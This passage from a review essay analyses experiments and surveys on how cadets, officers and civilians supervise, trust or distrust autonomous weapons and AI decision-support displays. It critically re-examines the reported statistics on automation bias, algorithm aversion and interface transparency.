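Lushenko's officers could give every system a high rating, whereas real designers have to give up some features to include others. Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024), a team in Australia and the Netherlands, put members of the public in the designers' position in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*. In an online exercise in 2023, they asked 1,980 Australians to improve two autonomous systems, a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs. Each feature had a price, and participants had to stay within a budget that covered only about a quarter of the options.

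The basic drone found and attacked targets by itself and hit the intended target 98% of the time. Participants could add any of seven features, as long as they stayed within the budget.

| Feature | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decision-making | 28% |
| Limits on where the drone can go | 26% |
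| Attachment for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Ability to fly in a swarm | 10% |

These shares add up to 193%, so the average participant chose about 1.9 features. If everyone had picked that many at random, each feature would have had a share of about 28%, which is what human-assisted decision-making received. Most participants might well have called human control important on a questionnaire, but they chose it no more often than chance when the other options included batteries and video.

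That average hides strong disagreement among participants. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues statistically sorted them into three groups whose members made similar choices. Nobody in the largest group (58% of participants) chose human assistance, while almost everyone in the smallest (19%) did. Everyone in the remaining group chose the emergency communication system, and 42% also chose human assistance. Lushenko's average effects could hide similar divisions among officers.

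People's views also depended on the weapon. The basic submarine blew up a mine by itself if it was at least 99% certain. About 31% of participants left it fully autonomous, 61% required human permission when certainty was below 99%, and about 7% wanted a human to approve every detonation. Many said that a mistake deep under water was unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas bombs could kill innocent people. But the two exercises offered different features in different ways, so the numbers cannot be compared directly.

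On a cruder, direct question about autonomous systems that can detect and strike a target, 54% of participants supported developing them and 33% did not. Most of the opponents made an exception for systems that are better than humans at the task, and only 8% of all participants opposed even those.

The team asked participants to explain their choices. The researchers had included video recordings mainly to hold people accountable, but many participants wanted them to check whether the drone had hit the right target, or to improve the drone. Some chose the emergency communication system because telephones had failed during bushfires where they lived. Without that explanation, a reader might have thought they wanted a better link between the drone and its operator.

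Prices also affect the results. The team set them with help from experts to make the choices realistic, but a feature can be popular because people value it or because it is cheap. If human assistance had cost half as much, more than 28% might have chosen it. The shares describe what people would buy at those prices, so they cannot serve as a general ranking of values.

### A version for officers

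The drone's seven features included no screens or controls, and the participants were civilians who would never have to operate it. But the method could suit lieutenants well, because they would have to choose between a better weapon and a better way of supervising it.

Suppose that each lieutenant has eight points to spend on the sentry weapon. (The features and prices are invented.)

| Feature | Price in points |
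|---|---|
| Night camera that raises accuracy after dark from 70% to 80% | 6 |
| Stop switch that works with gloves | 3 |
| Simpler tablet with everything on one screen | 3 |
| Display of the next target before the weapon fires | 4 |
| Warning when accuracy falls | 2 |

With eight points, a lieutenant could choose the camera and the warning, or the stop switch, the simpler tablet and the warning. Eight points are not enough for both the camera and the simpler tablet, so an officer who rates accuracy and ease of use as equally important on a questionnaire would have to choose between them here.

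Engineers would need to supply realistic prices, and money may be the wrong unit. A lieutenant does not pay for the weapon but does have to find soldiers to carry it and time to train them, so using kilograms or days of training might lead to more thoughtful choices. Researchers could also vary the prices randomly among lieutenants. If the simpler tablet remained popular when its price rose from three points to five, a low price would not explain its popularity.

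Lieutenants and the soldiers who operate such weapons should help to draw up the list of attributes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues based their list on discussions with engineers, lawyers, ethicists and campaigning organisations. A list for officers that left out gloves, glare or radio failures would have the same gap as Lushenko's experiments.

Sample size would be a problem in a survey of officers. With 1,980 participants, the margin of error on a share is about 2 percentage points. With 100 officers it would be about 10, too wide to tell most of the features in the Australian study apart. About 400 officers would reduce it to 5. An army could probably find that many lieutenants and cadets in its schools, but it might struggle to find 400 who had used an armed robot.

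The researchers could partly make up for that inexperience by having a randomly chosen half of the officers spend a night with a working simulator before they design anything. If these officers bought the simpler tablet more often than the other officers did, the simulator would be the likely reason. The researchers could then build the most popular designs and count how many wrong shots soldiers stop with each. Officers might prefer the simpler tablet but stop more wrong shots with the display of the next target.

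## Experiments on how cadets and soldiers use machine advice

Four recent experiments with cadets and soldiers give some evidence of whether officers with a picture on a screen and a few seconds to decide would accept a machine's mistake or ignore a correct warning, which ratings of imagined weapons can't show. In all four, the machine or human adviser only gave advice and a participant made every decision, so the results are about decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons.

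### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, all future army lieutenants, had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets compared each aircraft with a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first judged five practice pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more pictures, for which they had only 10 or 7 seconds and could not see every feature clearly.

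After each first answer, the cadets usually received advice from a "team member". The researchers varied three things about it at random:

- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still under test
- whether the advice was right or wrong.

The experiment had eight kinds of advice and a ninth condition with no advice. The cadets then saw their first answer again and could keep it or change it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

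The cadets changed 6.5% of their answers and the young civilians 11.6%. Kahn and colleagues' summary tables give 14% and 23% instead, without explanation, but the cadets changed their answers less often by either count. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets. They paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, changing 8.5% of their answers when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still under test. The civilians changed about 11.5% in both cases.

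Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told about testing, but in this experiment that information had nothing to do with accuracy. The researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" adviser made as many mistakes as the other one. A lieutenant who reads "extensively tested" on the sentry weapon's tablet might relax in the same way after dark, even if all the tests took place by day.

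### Two figures for the same mistake

Kahn and colleagues counted an answer as automation bias if someone changed it to match wrong advice from the AI. They used only the five easier pictures, because people could check that advice against what they saw. The cadets made this mistake 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. In a regression that adjusted for other differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%.

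Most of the gap between these pairs of figures comes from what the researchers divided by. The table divides the cadets' 20 mistakes by all 516 easy trials with AI advice, but the advice was correct in about half of those trials, and nobody can follow wrong advice without receiving any. The regression uses only trials with wrong advice. Dividing the table's mistakes by half of the trials gives almost the same result:

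- cadets: 20 ÷ 258 ≈ 7.8%
- civilians: 143 ÷ 796 ≈ 18.0%

The higher figures are a better measure of how often people follow an AI that is wrong. The cadets followed a wrong AI less than half as often as the civilians on either calculation.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem, because they seem to include people whose first answer already matched the AI's correct one. Kahn and colleagues counted a case of aversion whenever the AI was right and the person did not switch to its answer, even though these people had nothing to change. They report rates of 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians, and conclude that aversion was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias.

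Some of the cadets' 229 cases of "aversion" were almost certainly not real rejections of advice. There were about 258 trials with correct advice, so for all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets would have had to misidentify at least 89% of those aircraft at first. In fact, they had identified 77% correctly.

If the cadets' first answers were as accurate in the easy trials as in practice, the real numbers would be roughly as follows.

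| AI's advice | Trials | First answer agreed with the advice | Advice contradicted the first answer | Cadet switched to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 258 | 199 | 59 | 29 |
| Wrong | 258 | 59 | 199 | 20 |

On this estimate, the cadets accepted about half of the AI's useful corrections (29 of 59) and a tenth of its harmful ones (20 of 199). If time pressure had reduced the accuracy of their first answers to 65%, the shares would be 32% and 12%. Either way, they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. The civilians had a practice score of 52%, barely better than chance. By the same method, they accepted about 20% of the useful corrections and 35% of the harmful ones, or 28% of each if their first answers were 65% accurate.

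The 44% figure therefore doesn't show that cadets distrust machines, that they reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice, or that they were as averse to machine advice as the civilians. They may have rejected good advice and followed bad advice less often than the civilians did, while still refusing at least half of the corrections that would have helped them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Counting only the trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer would at least exclude cases where people had nothing to change.

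### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their military education and what they had learned about AI, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets scored about twice as high as the civilians on a short test of AI knowledge. West Point teaches all its cadets something about working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine".

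But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. Someone who can't tell two aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice and no basis for noticing when it is wrong. The regression adjusted for practice scores, which had no clear effect. But those scores came from five pictures, a rough test of skill, so adjusting for them leaves some of the real difference in skill unaccounted for.

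The groups differed in other ways too. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The cadets attended one selective American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, when AI was less familiar. Of the cadets invited, 44.6% completed the survey, for which they received a small bonus in a compulsory course.

The regression, which covered 870 trials, showed no sign that people with more knowledge and experience of AI followed wrong advice less often than others in the same group. Answers to a questionnaire about trust in AI did not predict people's mistakes either. Cadets and civilians had nearly the same average trust score (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often.

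An academy could test the training directly by teaching a randomly chosen half of a year group about AI errors in the autumn, then giving everyone the aircraft task, then teaching the other half in the spring.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

Unlike the aircraft task, the experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* involved a simulated weapon. In August and September 2024, cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy each played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets aimed with a mouse and decided whether to shoot in 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long.

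In every clip, a stranger appeared and eventually produced an object, which was a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadets' orders allowed them to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent, and they knew that local civilians might carry weapons. The researchers counted shooting as correct if the person produced a rifle or gun, and holding fire as correct otherwise.

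Two thirds of the clips had text labels like those produced by Athena AI, a commercial targeting aid. Half of these labels were wrong. The first 54 cadets saw clear video, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets.

| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
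|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video (54 cadets) | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred video (27 cadets) | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The publication presents these percentages as results for the rifle and camera clips, but they match its averages for both series.) The labels still had no significant effect in the blurred clips, where the cadets did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones.

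This result could mean that labels don't matter or that the experiment was too small to show that they do. Its statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect, was low. There were about 216 decisions for each kind of label in the clear round and 108 in the blurred round. If all the decisions were independent, the margin of error on the difference between correct and incorrect labels would be about 8 percentage points in the clear round and 12 in the blurred one. The true difference would have had to be about 11 points with clear video and 18 with blurred video for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

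At West Point, wrong advice changed about 8% of the answers cadets gave after receiving it. The Australian experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size. Even a 3-point difference, or three extra mistakes in every hundred decisions, would matter to a platoon whose patrols return past a gun. Detecting it reliably would take about 3,000 decisions for each kind of label, or about 750 cadets watching 12 clips each.

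Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that both the fears and the hopes about such labels may be premature, at least in simple situations where people trust their own eyes. Their data support this conclusion if "premature" means unproven, but do not show that labels are harmless.

### Shooting a person with a camera

The most common mistake was shooting someone who held an unusually shaped camera. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of a correct decision was about 94% when a person in uniform held a rifle in clear video with an incorrect label. It fell to 32% when the person held the camera instead, and to 20% when the video was also blurred.

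The figures suggest that the cadets were too ready to shoot, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that they tended to hesitate before pulling the trigger. In clear video, the cadets were right 96.1% of the times they held fire and 68.9% of the times they shot. Since 77.6% of all their decisions were correct, they must have fired in about two thirds of the clips, but only half of the strangers produced a gun or rifle.

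A correct label could have been most useful in these camera clips. However, the model estimates the labels' average effect on a whole series, including the rifle clips, in which most cadets were right anyway. It would therefore underestimate the effect of a label that helped only in the camera clips. The researchers could analyse those clips separately, but with only about 54 clear-video decisions for each kind of label, they would again detect only a large effect.

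The cadets mostly felt sure of their decisions, even the wrong ones. They were more confident with blurred video than with clear video, although they made more mistakes with it. They also thought the labels had affected them more than the results can confirm. In the blurred round, cadets reported a positive influence from 37.7% of correct labels and a negative one from 45.2% of incorrect labels. They might have looked at the label again if they had been unsure about the camera, and an on-screen warning is unlikely to help an officer who sees no reason to read it.

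### Trust after a first visible error

Many of the Australian cadets wrote afterwards that they had stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake, even when later labels were correct. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take this as evidence that trust in AI is fragile. Such a loss of trust would also be much faster than the gradual adjustment that Lee and Moray modelled among operators of a simulated plant.

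The labels in this experiment were wrong half the time, so they were no better than a coin toss for telling whether someone was holding a gun or a phone. The cadets who ignored them were therefore right to do so. The researchers recommend that future experiments use labels that are right about 80% of the time.

The evidence also comes only from the cadets' comments. Because the cadets saw the clips in random order, the team could compare each cadet's decisions before and after the first wrong label. That would show whether the cadets stopped using the labels or only felt that they had.

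How much one mistake should reduce an officer's trust depends on what the officer already knew. Imagine a lieutenant who has just received the sentry weapon and considers it equally likely to be right 95% of the time or 70% of the time. (These beliefs are invented.) It then makes a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is the better weapon becomes:

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ [(0.5 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 0.30)] ≈ 14%

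This lieutenant could reasonably lose a lot of trust in the weapon. But if its next six decisions were all correct, the chance would be back to about 50%. Someone who never relied on the weapon again, however well it performed, would be undertrusting it. A lieutenant who had seen the results of thousands of realistic trials should hardly change their estimate after one mistake, unless something about the situation was new.

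Trust is harder to recover in practice, because a lieutenant who has switched the sentry off cannot watch it make six correct decisions. The first mistake the lieutenant sees may also be a shot at a returning patrol, and the lieutenant could sensibly refuse to risk another, even if the weapon is usually right. If the sentry had a mode in which it marked what it would have attacked but could not fire, the lieutenant could check its decisions again without that risk.

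### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is the largest of the four studies and was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real decision-support system for military targeting, with the same interface and functions. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the plan was to have participants assess intelligence about targets from either AI or human analysts, and see which they deferred to more.

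The participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) adds that this was especially true when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

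The abstract is a little more cautious. It reports that the extra detail, which it calls "explainable AI" features, reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. Schneier (2026) reprinted the abstract on a security blog in *AI for Military Support*. A commenter there, citing the paper's figures, described the explanation as three points of source data for each strike. Unlike a bare confidence score, the sources behind a recommendation could give an officer something to check.

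Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of these effects. "Disappeared" may mean only that the remaining gap was too small to detect. If the 2,015 people were divided equally between two experiments and two sources, and each judged one strike, the margin of error on the gap in either experiment would be about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points could remain with the explanations and go undetected.

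Lower approval of AI recommendations is not necessarily a mistake. The participants undertrusted the AI if they had reason to know that its information was as good as the human officers'. If they had no way to judge its accuracy, hesitating over a strike that might kill many civilians seems reasonable. More approvals after an explanation are an improvement only if the additional strikes were justified. A stronger test would include detectable errors in some recommendations and measure whether explanations lead people to approve more of the sound recommendations and fewer of the flawed ones.

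It is also unclear why the Israeli personnel preferred human sources while the West Point cadets treated humans and AI almost alike. The cadets were naming aircraft in a classroom exercise and could often check the answer themselves, whereas the Israelis were deciding whether to approve an attack and depended on intelligence supplied to them. The effect of collateral damage suggests that the source matters more as the stakes rise. If so, results from harmless tasks would be a poor guide to how officers use AI when lives are at risk.

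An AI's advice can lead to more attacks even if officers are reluctant to follow it. Shereshevsky gives an example in which human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI identifies 50 in a day. At that pace, the AI would propose 18,250 targets a year, and officers who approved only one in ten would still approve 1,825.

Even so, this experiment provides some of the best evidence so far that an interface's explanations can change a military decision. The Australian cadets of 2019 had rated transparency as more important to their trust than ease of use. The Israeli result shows that transparency affects what people do, but it does not compare that effect with that of ease of use.

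### A robot's advice about whose lives to risk

The fourth experiment, reported in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), was about moral advice. Researchers from two American universities, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the US Air Force Academy had 62 cadets work with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets, chosen at random, and a human for the other 21. Both advisers gave the same kinds of help, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

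At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which either soldiers or civilians had to die. The cadets chose three times from five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They first chose without advice. They chose again after the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, which meant more civilian deaths, and a third time after it recommended protecting civilians, which meant more soldier deaths.

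After the first recommendation, 48.8% of the cadets with a robot and 47.6% of those with a human changed their choice. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second recommendation. Sixteen of the 30 ended up with their original choice. Overall, about a third of the cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their first choice.

The nearly equal percentages do not prove that robots and humans are equally persuasive, because with groups of 41 and 21, the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because they had thought about the question again. The advice to protect civilians always came last, so it is unclear whether it was persuasive because it was recent or because many cadets had leaned that way from the beginning.

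The cadets' explanations differed between the two groups. One cadet with a robot adviser wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others considered the robot useful for intelligence but not for moral advice. Nobody with a human adviser questioned whether he could reason morally, although one cadet called him an idiot. Yet the robot's first recommendation changed about as many choices as the human's, so here too, what people said about trust was a poor guide to what influenced them.

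Nobody can call these changes overtrust or undertrust, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer. But they suggest how a weapon could influence its supervisor before it fires. When activating the sentry, the lieutenant might have to decide how much certainty to require before it shoots, and so how much danger to accept for the platoon and passing civilians. If the tablet recommended a setting, the lieutenant might adopt it while believing the choice was their own.

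### Overtrust and undertrust

The four experiments do not support a general claim that soldiers either obey machines or reject them.

| Experiment | Signs of overtrust | Signs of undertrust | Why the result is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (Kahn and colleagues) | Cadets followed about 8% of the AI's wrong advice | They may have refused half or more of its useful corrections | The published counts include cadets who had nothing to change |
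| Labels (Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) | Wrong labels had no clear effect | Correct labels had no clear effect either | There were few cadets, and the labels were wrong half the time |
| Targeting replica (*Black Box Warfare*) | None found | People approved fewer strikes based on AI, unless they had more detail | Approval does not show whether a strike was justified |
| Moral advice (*Robots in the moral loop*) | About half changed their choice after advice from a robot or a human | Some voiced distrust of the robot | There was no right answer and no group without advice |

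Overtrust was less common than much writing about automation bias would suggest, perhaps because the participants usually had some basis for disagreeing with the machine. The cadets could look at the aircraft's tail or the object in the stranger's hand, and the cadets facing the dilemma had their own moral views. An officer who sees only a symbol on a map has less information for checking the machine's judgement.

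Another reason may be that the machine was wrong so often. Half of the advice at West Point and half of the Australian labels were incorrect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. By day, the invented sentry is right 95% of the time, so it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of making no mistake in the first ten approaches. Most lieutenants would therefore see ten successes before a failure, and by then they might be much less watchful than cadets who had just seen several wrong labels.

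None of the four teams varied how easy the controls were to use. A harder interface might make people check the machine's advice less, because checking takes more effort, or check it more, because the interface slows them down.

### Interrupting instead of answering

In all of these experiments, a person had to act before anything else could happen, whereas an autonomous weapon acts unless the officer interrupts it. At West Point, participants had to enter a final answer on the screen after each piece of advice. In Australia, the gun fired only if the cadet clicked.

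Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The West Point experiment could measure only errors of commission. In the condition without advice, cadets did not get a second chance to answer, so Kahn and colleagues could not see whether the absence of advice would have led them to miss something. For a lieutenant supervising an autonomous sentry, errors of omission may be the greater danger.

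The aircraft task would need only a few changes to test this. The AI would identify each aircraft, and its decision would take effect after seven seconds unless the cadet stopped it. It would be wrong about one picture in twenty instead of half of them, and the cadet would also have to answer radio messages. To stop a decision, some cadets would press a button once and others would press it three times, so the researchers could measure how ease of use affects the number of mistakes cadets stop.

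A soldier's skill at judging targets would not be enough to predict the result. Suppose the soldier at the sentry's console judges 85% of approaches correctly, as in the earlier example, and always overrules the weapon when they disagree. A soldier who watches every approach makes 15 mistakes in every hundred, by day or by night. If other work allows the soldier to watch only half of them, the weapon decides the rest alone. The total then rises to 7.5 + 15 = 22.5 mistakes by night but falls to 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 by day, when the weapon is the better judge and the soldier has fewer chances to overrule it.

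## Experiments on displays that explain what a machine is doing

The display may be a supervising officer's only way to notice that a weapon is about to make a mistake. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and elsewhere have tested how much a display should explain. Displays that give reasons for a machine's choice have often helped people accept its good plans and reject its bad ones. But some displays raised trust without helping people catch errors. In one experiment, people accepted the fewest bad recommendations with the display they rated lowest for trust and usability.

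### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on around you. In that theory, people perceive what is there, understand what it means, and predict what will happen next. Chen and colleagues sort the information on a machine's display by the same three steps.

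One of their examples is the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that accompanies infantry on foot. Its screen might look like this (the messages are invented):

| Level | What the display covers | Sample screen for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the machine is doing: its condition, goal and plan | "Moving to the next observation point." A map shows the route, and the battery icon is green. |
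| 2 | Why: its reasons and the limits on its choices | "Avoiding the field: rough ground may cause overheating." A hazard icon marks the field. |
| 3 | What it predicts, and how sure it is | "Arrival in 12 minutes with 40% battery." The line for the last part of the route widens because the robot's path there is uncertain. |

Level 2 also covers gaps in the machine's information. If the robot has no information about radio reception ahead, the display can show a radio mast icon, prompting the soldier to confirm that there will be a signal.

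Chen and colleagues suggest that a display can skip the level that gives reasons in an urgent situation, when an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result. The sentry weapon's tablet, for example, might show only a countdown to the shot and the chance of hitting an attacker. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a 2017 review for the Australian defence department, Bhaskara pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

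Chen and colleagues aim for calibrated trust. They state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that shows that a machine is unreliable should make people trust it less.

### Where the cadets' five items fit

The Australian cadets in the 2019 study rated five kinds of information that a robot might give its supervisor. Three of the five kinds fit the model fairly well.

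| Item the cadets rated | Place in the model |
|---|---|
| What the robot plans to do | Level 1 |
| How much risk it will take in targeting decisions | Level 2, as a limit on its choices |
| How confident it is in the decisions behind its actions | Level 3, as uncertainty |
| Whether it has understood a command | Mostly outside, though one level 1 example touches on it |
| Who authorised its actions | Outside |

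Even the third match is inexact, because Level 3 concerns uncertainty about the future, while a sentry's 62% confidence that a figure is an attacker reflects uncertainty about the present.

An explanation of the software's reasoning will not cover authorisation, because that is a decision made by people. A lieutenant who takes over at midnight still needs to know who armed the sentry and within what limits. In an imagined mission with a ground robot, Devitt likewise stresses regular reports and clear limits on the robot's authority.

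*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) later expanded the model to cover two-way communication and the division of work between people and machines. Confirming that a machine has understood a command fits well in the expanded model, but authorisation fits only partly, because knowing who is responsible for a task is different from knowing who approved a particular use of force.

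The cadets' list also has no item on why the weapon chose a particular target, which is the core of level 2. Their ratings therefore do not measure how much they would value the kind of explanation that most of the experiments tested.

### A display for a robot squad member

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the model with a simulation of the ground robot. Each of three groups of 15 college students used a different screen. The simplest screen had icons for the robot's battery, sensors, mechanics and radio, and each icon turned yellow or red as the condition of that part worsened. The next screen added map zones, such as rough ground or enemy jamming, that could explain these changes. The fullest screen also showed the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route and faded any zone that was uncertain.

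The students watched six missions and answered questions about what the robot was doing. Despite the warning in the 2014 report, the team predicted that more transparency would raise trust.

| Screen | Trust before | Trust after | Rated usability | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition only | 54.6 | 52.7 | 66.5 | 38.1 |
| Condition and reasons | 57.2 | 60.7 | 78.4 | 37.2 |
| Condition, reasons and predictions | 61.5 | 60.1 | 70.4 | 41.4 |

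Trust rose only in the group with the middle screen, by about 3.5 points on a scale from 11 to 77, or a third of a step per question. The change over time differed between the groups (p = 0.045, meaning that differences this large would arise 4.5% of the time if the screens had no effect). But no two groups differed reliably in pairwise comparisons, and a second trust questionnaire did not show this pattern. The groups' trust scores had also differed by up to seven points at the start, twice the size of the rise.

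The study's summary reports no significant differences in situation awareness, but a combined test of four questions that every group could answer was significant (p = 0.014). The groups' averages were close (78%, 78% and 76%), and no difference on any single question was significant. The students with the simplest screen did much worse when asked why the robot's condition had changed (31% correct, against 86% with the middle screen). The researchers left that question out of the comparison because the simplest screen did not show the answer.

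Workload and rated usability did not differ reliably either. Rated usability is a questionnaire score that is closer than workload to perceived ease of use. With 15 people per group, the experiment could detect only large effects, and Boyce and colleagues suggest treating it as a pilot study.

The students' comments may be more useful to designers. When asked which part of the screen had helped, 11 of the 15 students with the middle screen named the map zones. Of those with the fullest screen, 12 named the icons for the robot's current condition, three named the zones, and nobody named the predictions. Given more information, most of these students seem to have relied on the simplest part of it.

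In a later study with a redesigned display, Selkowitz and colleagues had each participant use four versions. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, trust was highest when the display covered all three levels but left out uncertainty, and workload did not change. People also predicted the robot's future condition better with that version, as would be expected, because the display showed them the prediction. Both studies measured understanding, trust and workload, but not whether people caught the robot's mistakes, so neither shows whether the extra trust was deserved.

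### Accepting and rejecting a machine's plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, measured how well people caught mistakes. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission, software proposed two plans and recommended one. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because the software did not account for outside information the student had received, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

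Bhaskara reports the percentages for the two fuller displays and the gains over the basic one, from which the rest of this table follows.

| Display | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Students with the basic display did only a little better than someone who accepted every recommendation, who would have been right in 62.5% of the missions. Showing uncertainty barely changed how often students accepted good plans, but it helped them reject many more bad ones. Students trusted the software's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, and rated both fuller displays as more usable. Neither workload nor decision time increased.

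These students could check the software's reasons against what they had read. If the software chose a boat for its speed, a student who had read that the commander wanted a quiet approach could see the problem. A lieutenant who knows that a patrol is due back at two o'clock could check the sentry's reasons in the same way.

The supporting information on Mercado and colleagues' displays was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A real weapon's display might show false supporting information, such as a box labelled "rifle" around a shovel.

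Catching most of the sentry's errors does not guarantee fewer mistakes in total. Suppose a soldier supervised the sentry and accepted 89% of its right decisions and rejected 81% of its wrong ones. By night, mistakes per hundred approaches would fall from 30 to (0.11 × 70) + (0.19 × 30) = 13.4. By day, they would rise from 5 to (0.11 × 95) + (0.19 × 5) = 11.4, because the soldier would overrule so many correct decisions. People would probably overrule a more reliable weapon less often, but the display would have to give them a reason to accept its decisions.

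### Specific doubts and general confidence

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, returned to the planning task with a changed interface and separated predictions from uncertainty. Students again performed best with the fullest display, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took longer to decide. Bhaskara, reviewing an earlier account of the work, adds that the fullest display was rated the least usable, although that account did not show whether the difference was more than chance. If it was, officers who chose the display that seemed easiest to use would pass over the one that made the students most accurate.

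*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment in which 131 Australian undergraduates each completed 200 missions with software that was right 75% of the time. A display with reasons and predictions made them faster and more accurate than a basic one did, lowered their workload, and raised their trust and usability ratings.

About half of the students also saw a label describing the software as "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. The labels made no overall difference. With the "somewhat" label, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and they decided more slowly.

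Showing uncertainty may have helped in Mercado's experiment because the messages were specific. One was that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain, so readers could see what to check. From a general confidence label, people learn only how wary to be. In an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, a common strategy among pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. A figure of 62% on the sentry's tablet could have the same effect, whereas "object in hand unclear" would give a soldier something to look for.

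### Trust without better error detection

In experiments by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages. Software recommended route changes. One group was given no reason for them, a second was given a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third was also told how old that information was, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, showing only the reason reduced the number of bad recommendations that people accepted. Adding the age of the report cancelled the benefit. An hour-old report is hard to interpret, because the fog may have cleared or become worse. According to Bhaskara, participants who saw only the reason gave lower trust ratings than those who also saw the report's age, and lower usability ratings than either of the other groups. An army that used these ratings to choose a display would probably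 have rejected the one that best helped people avoid accepting bad recommendations.

In the second experiment, participants already had information about both the original route and the alternative. Giving reasons no longer helped participants overall, and it seemed to make those prone to complacency perform worse. An explanation that helps an officer who knows little about the situation can therefore distract one who already knows enough.

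Explanations can also persuade people to accept advice even when it is wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two of their own earlier studies in which more transparency helped people accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which people with a more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice.

Researchers can separate persuasion from better judgement by calculating sensitivity, which measures how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones:

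sensitivity = z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

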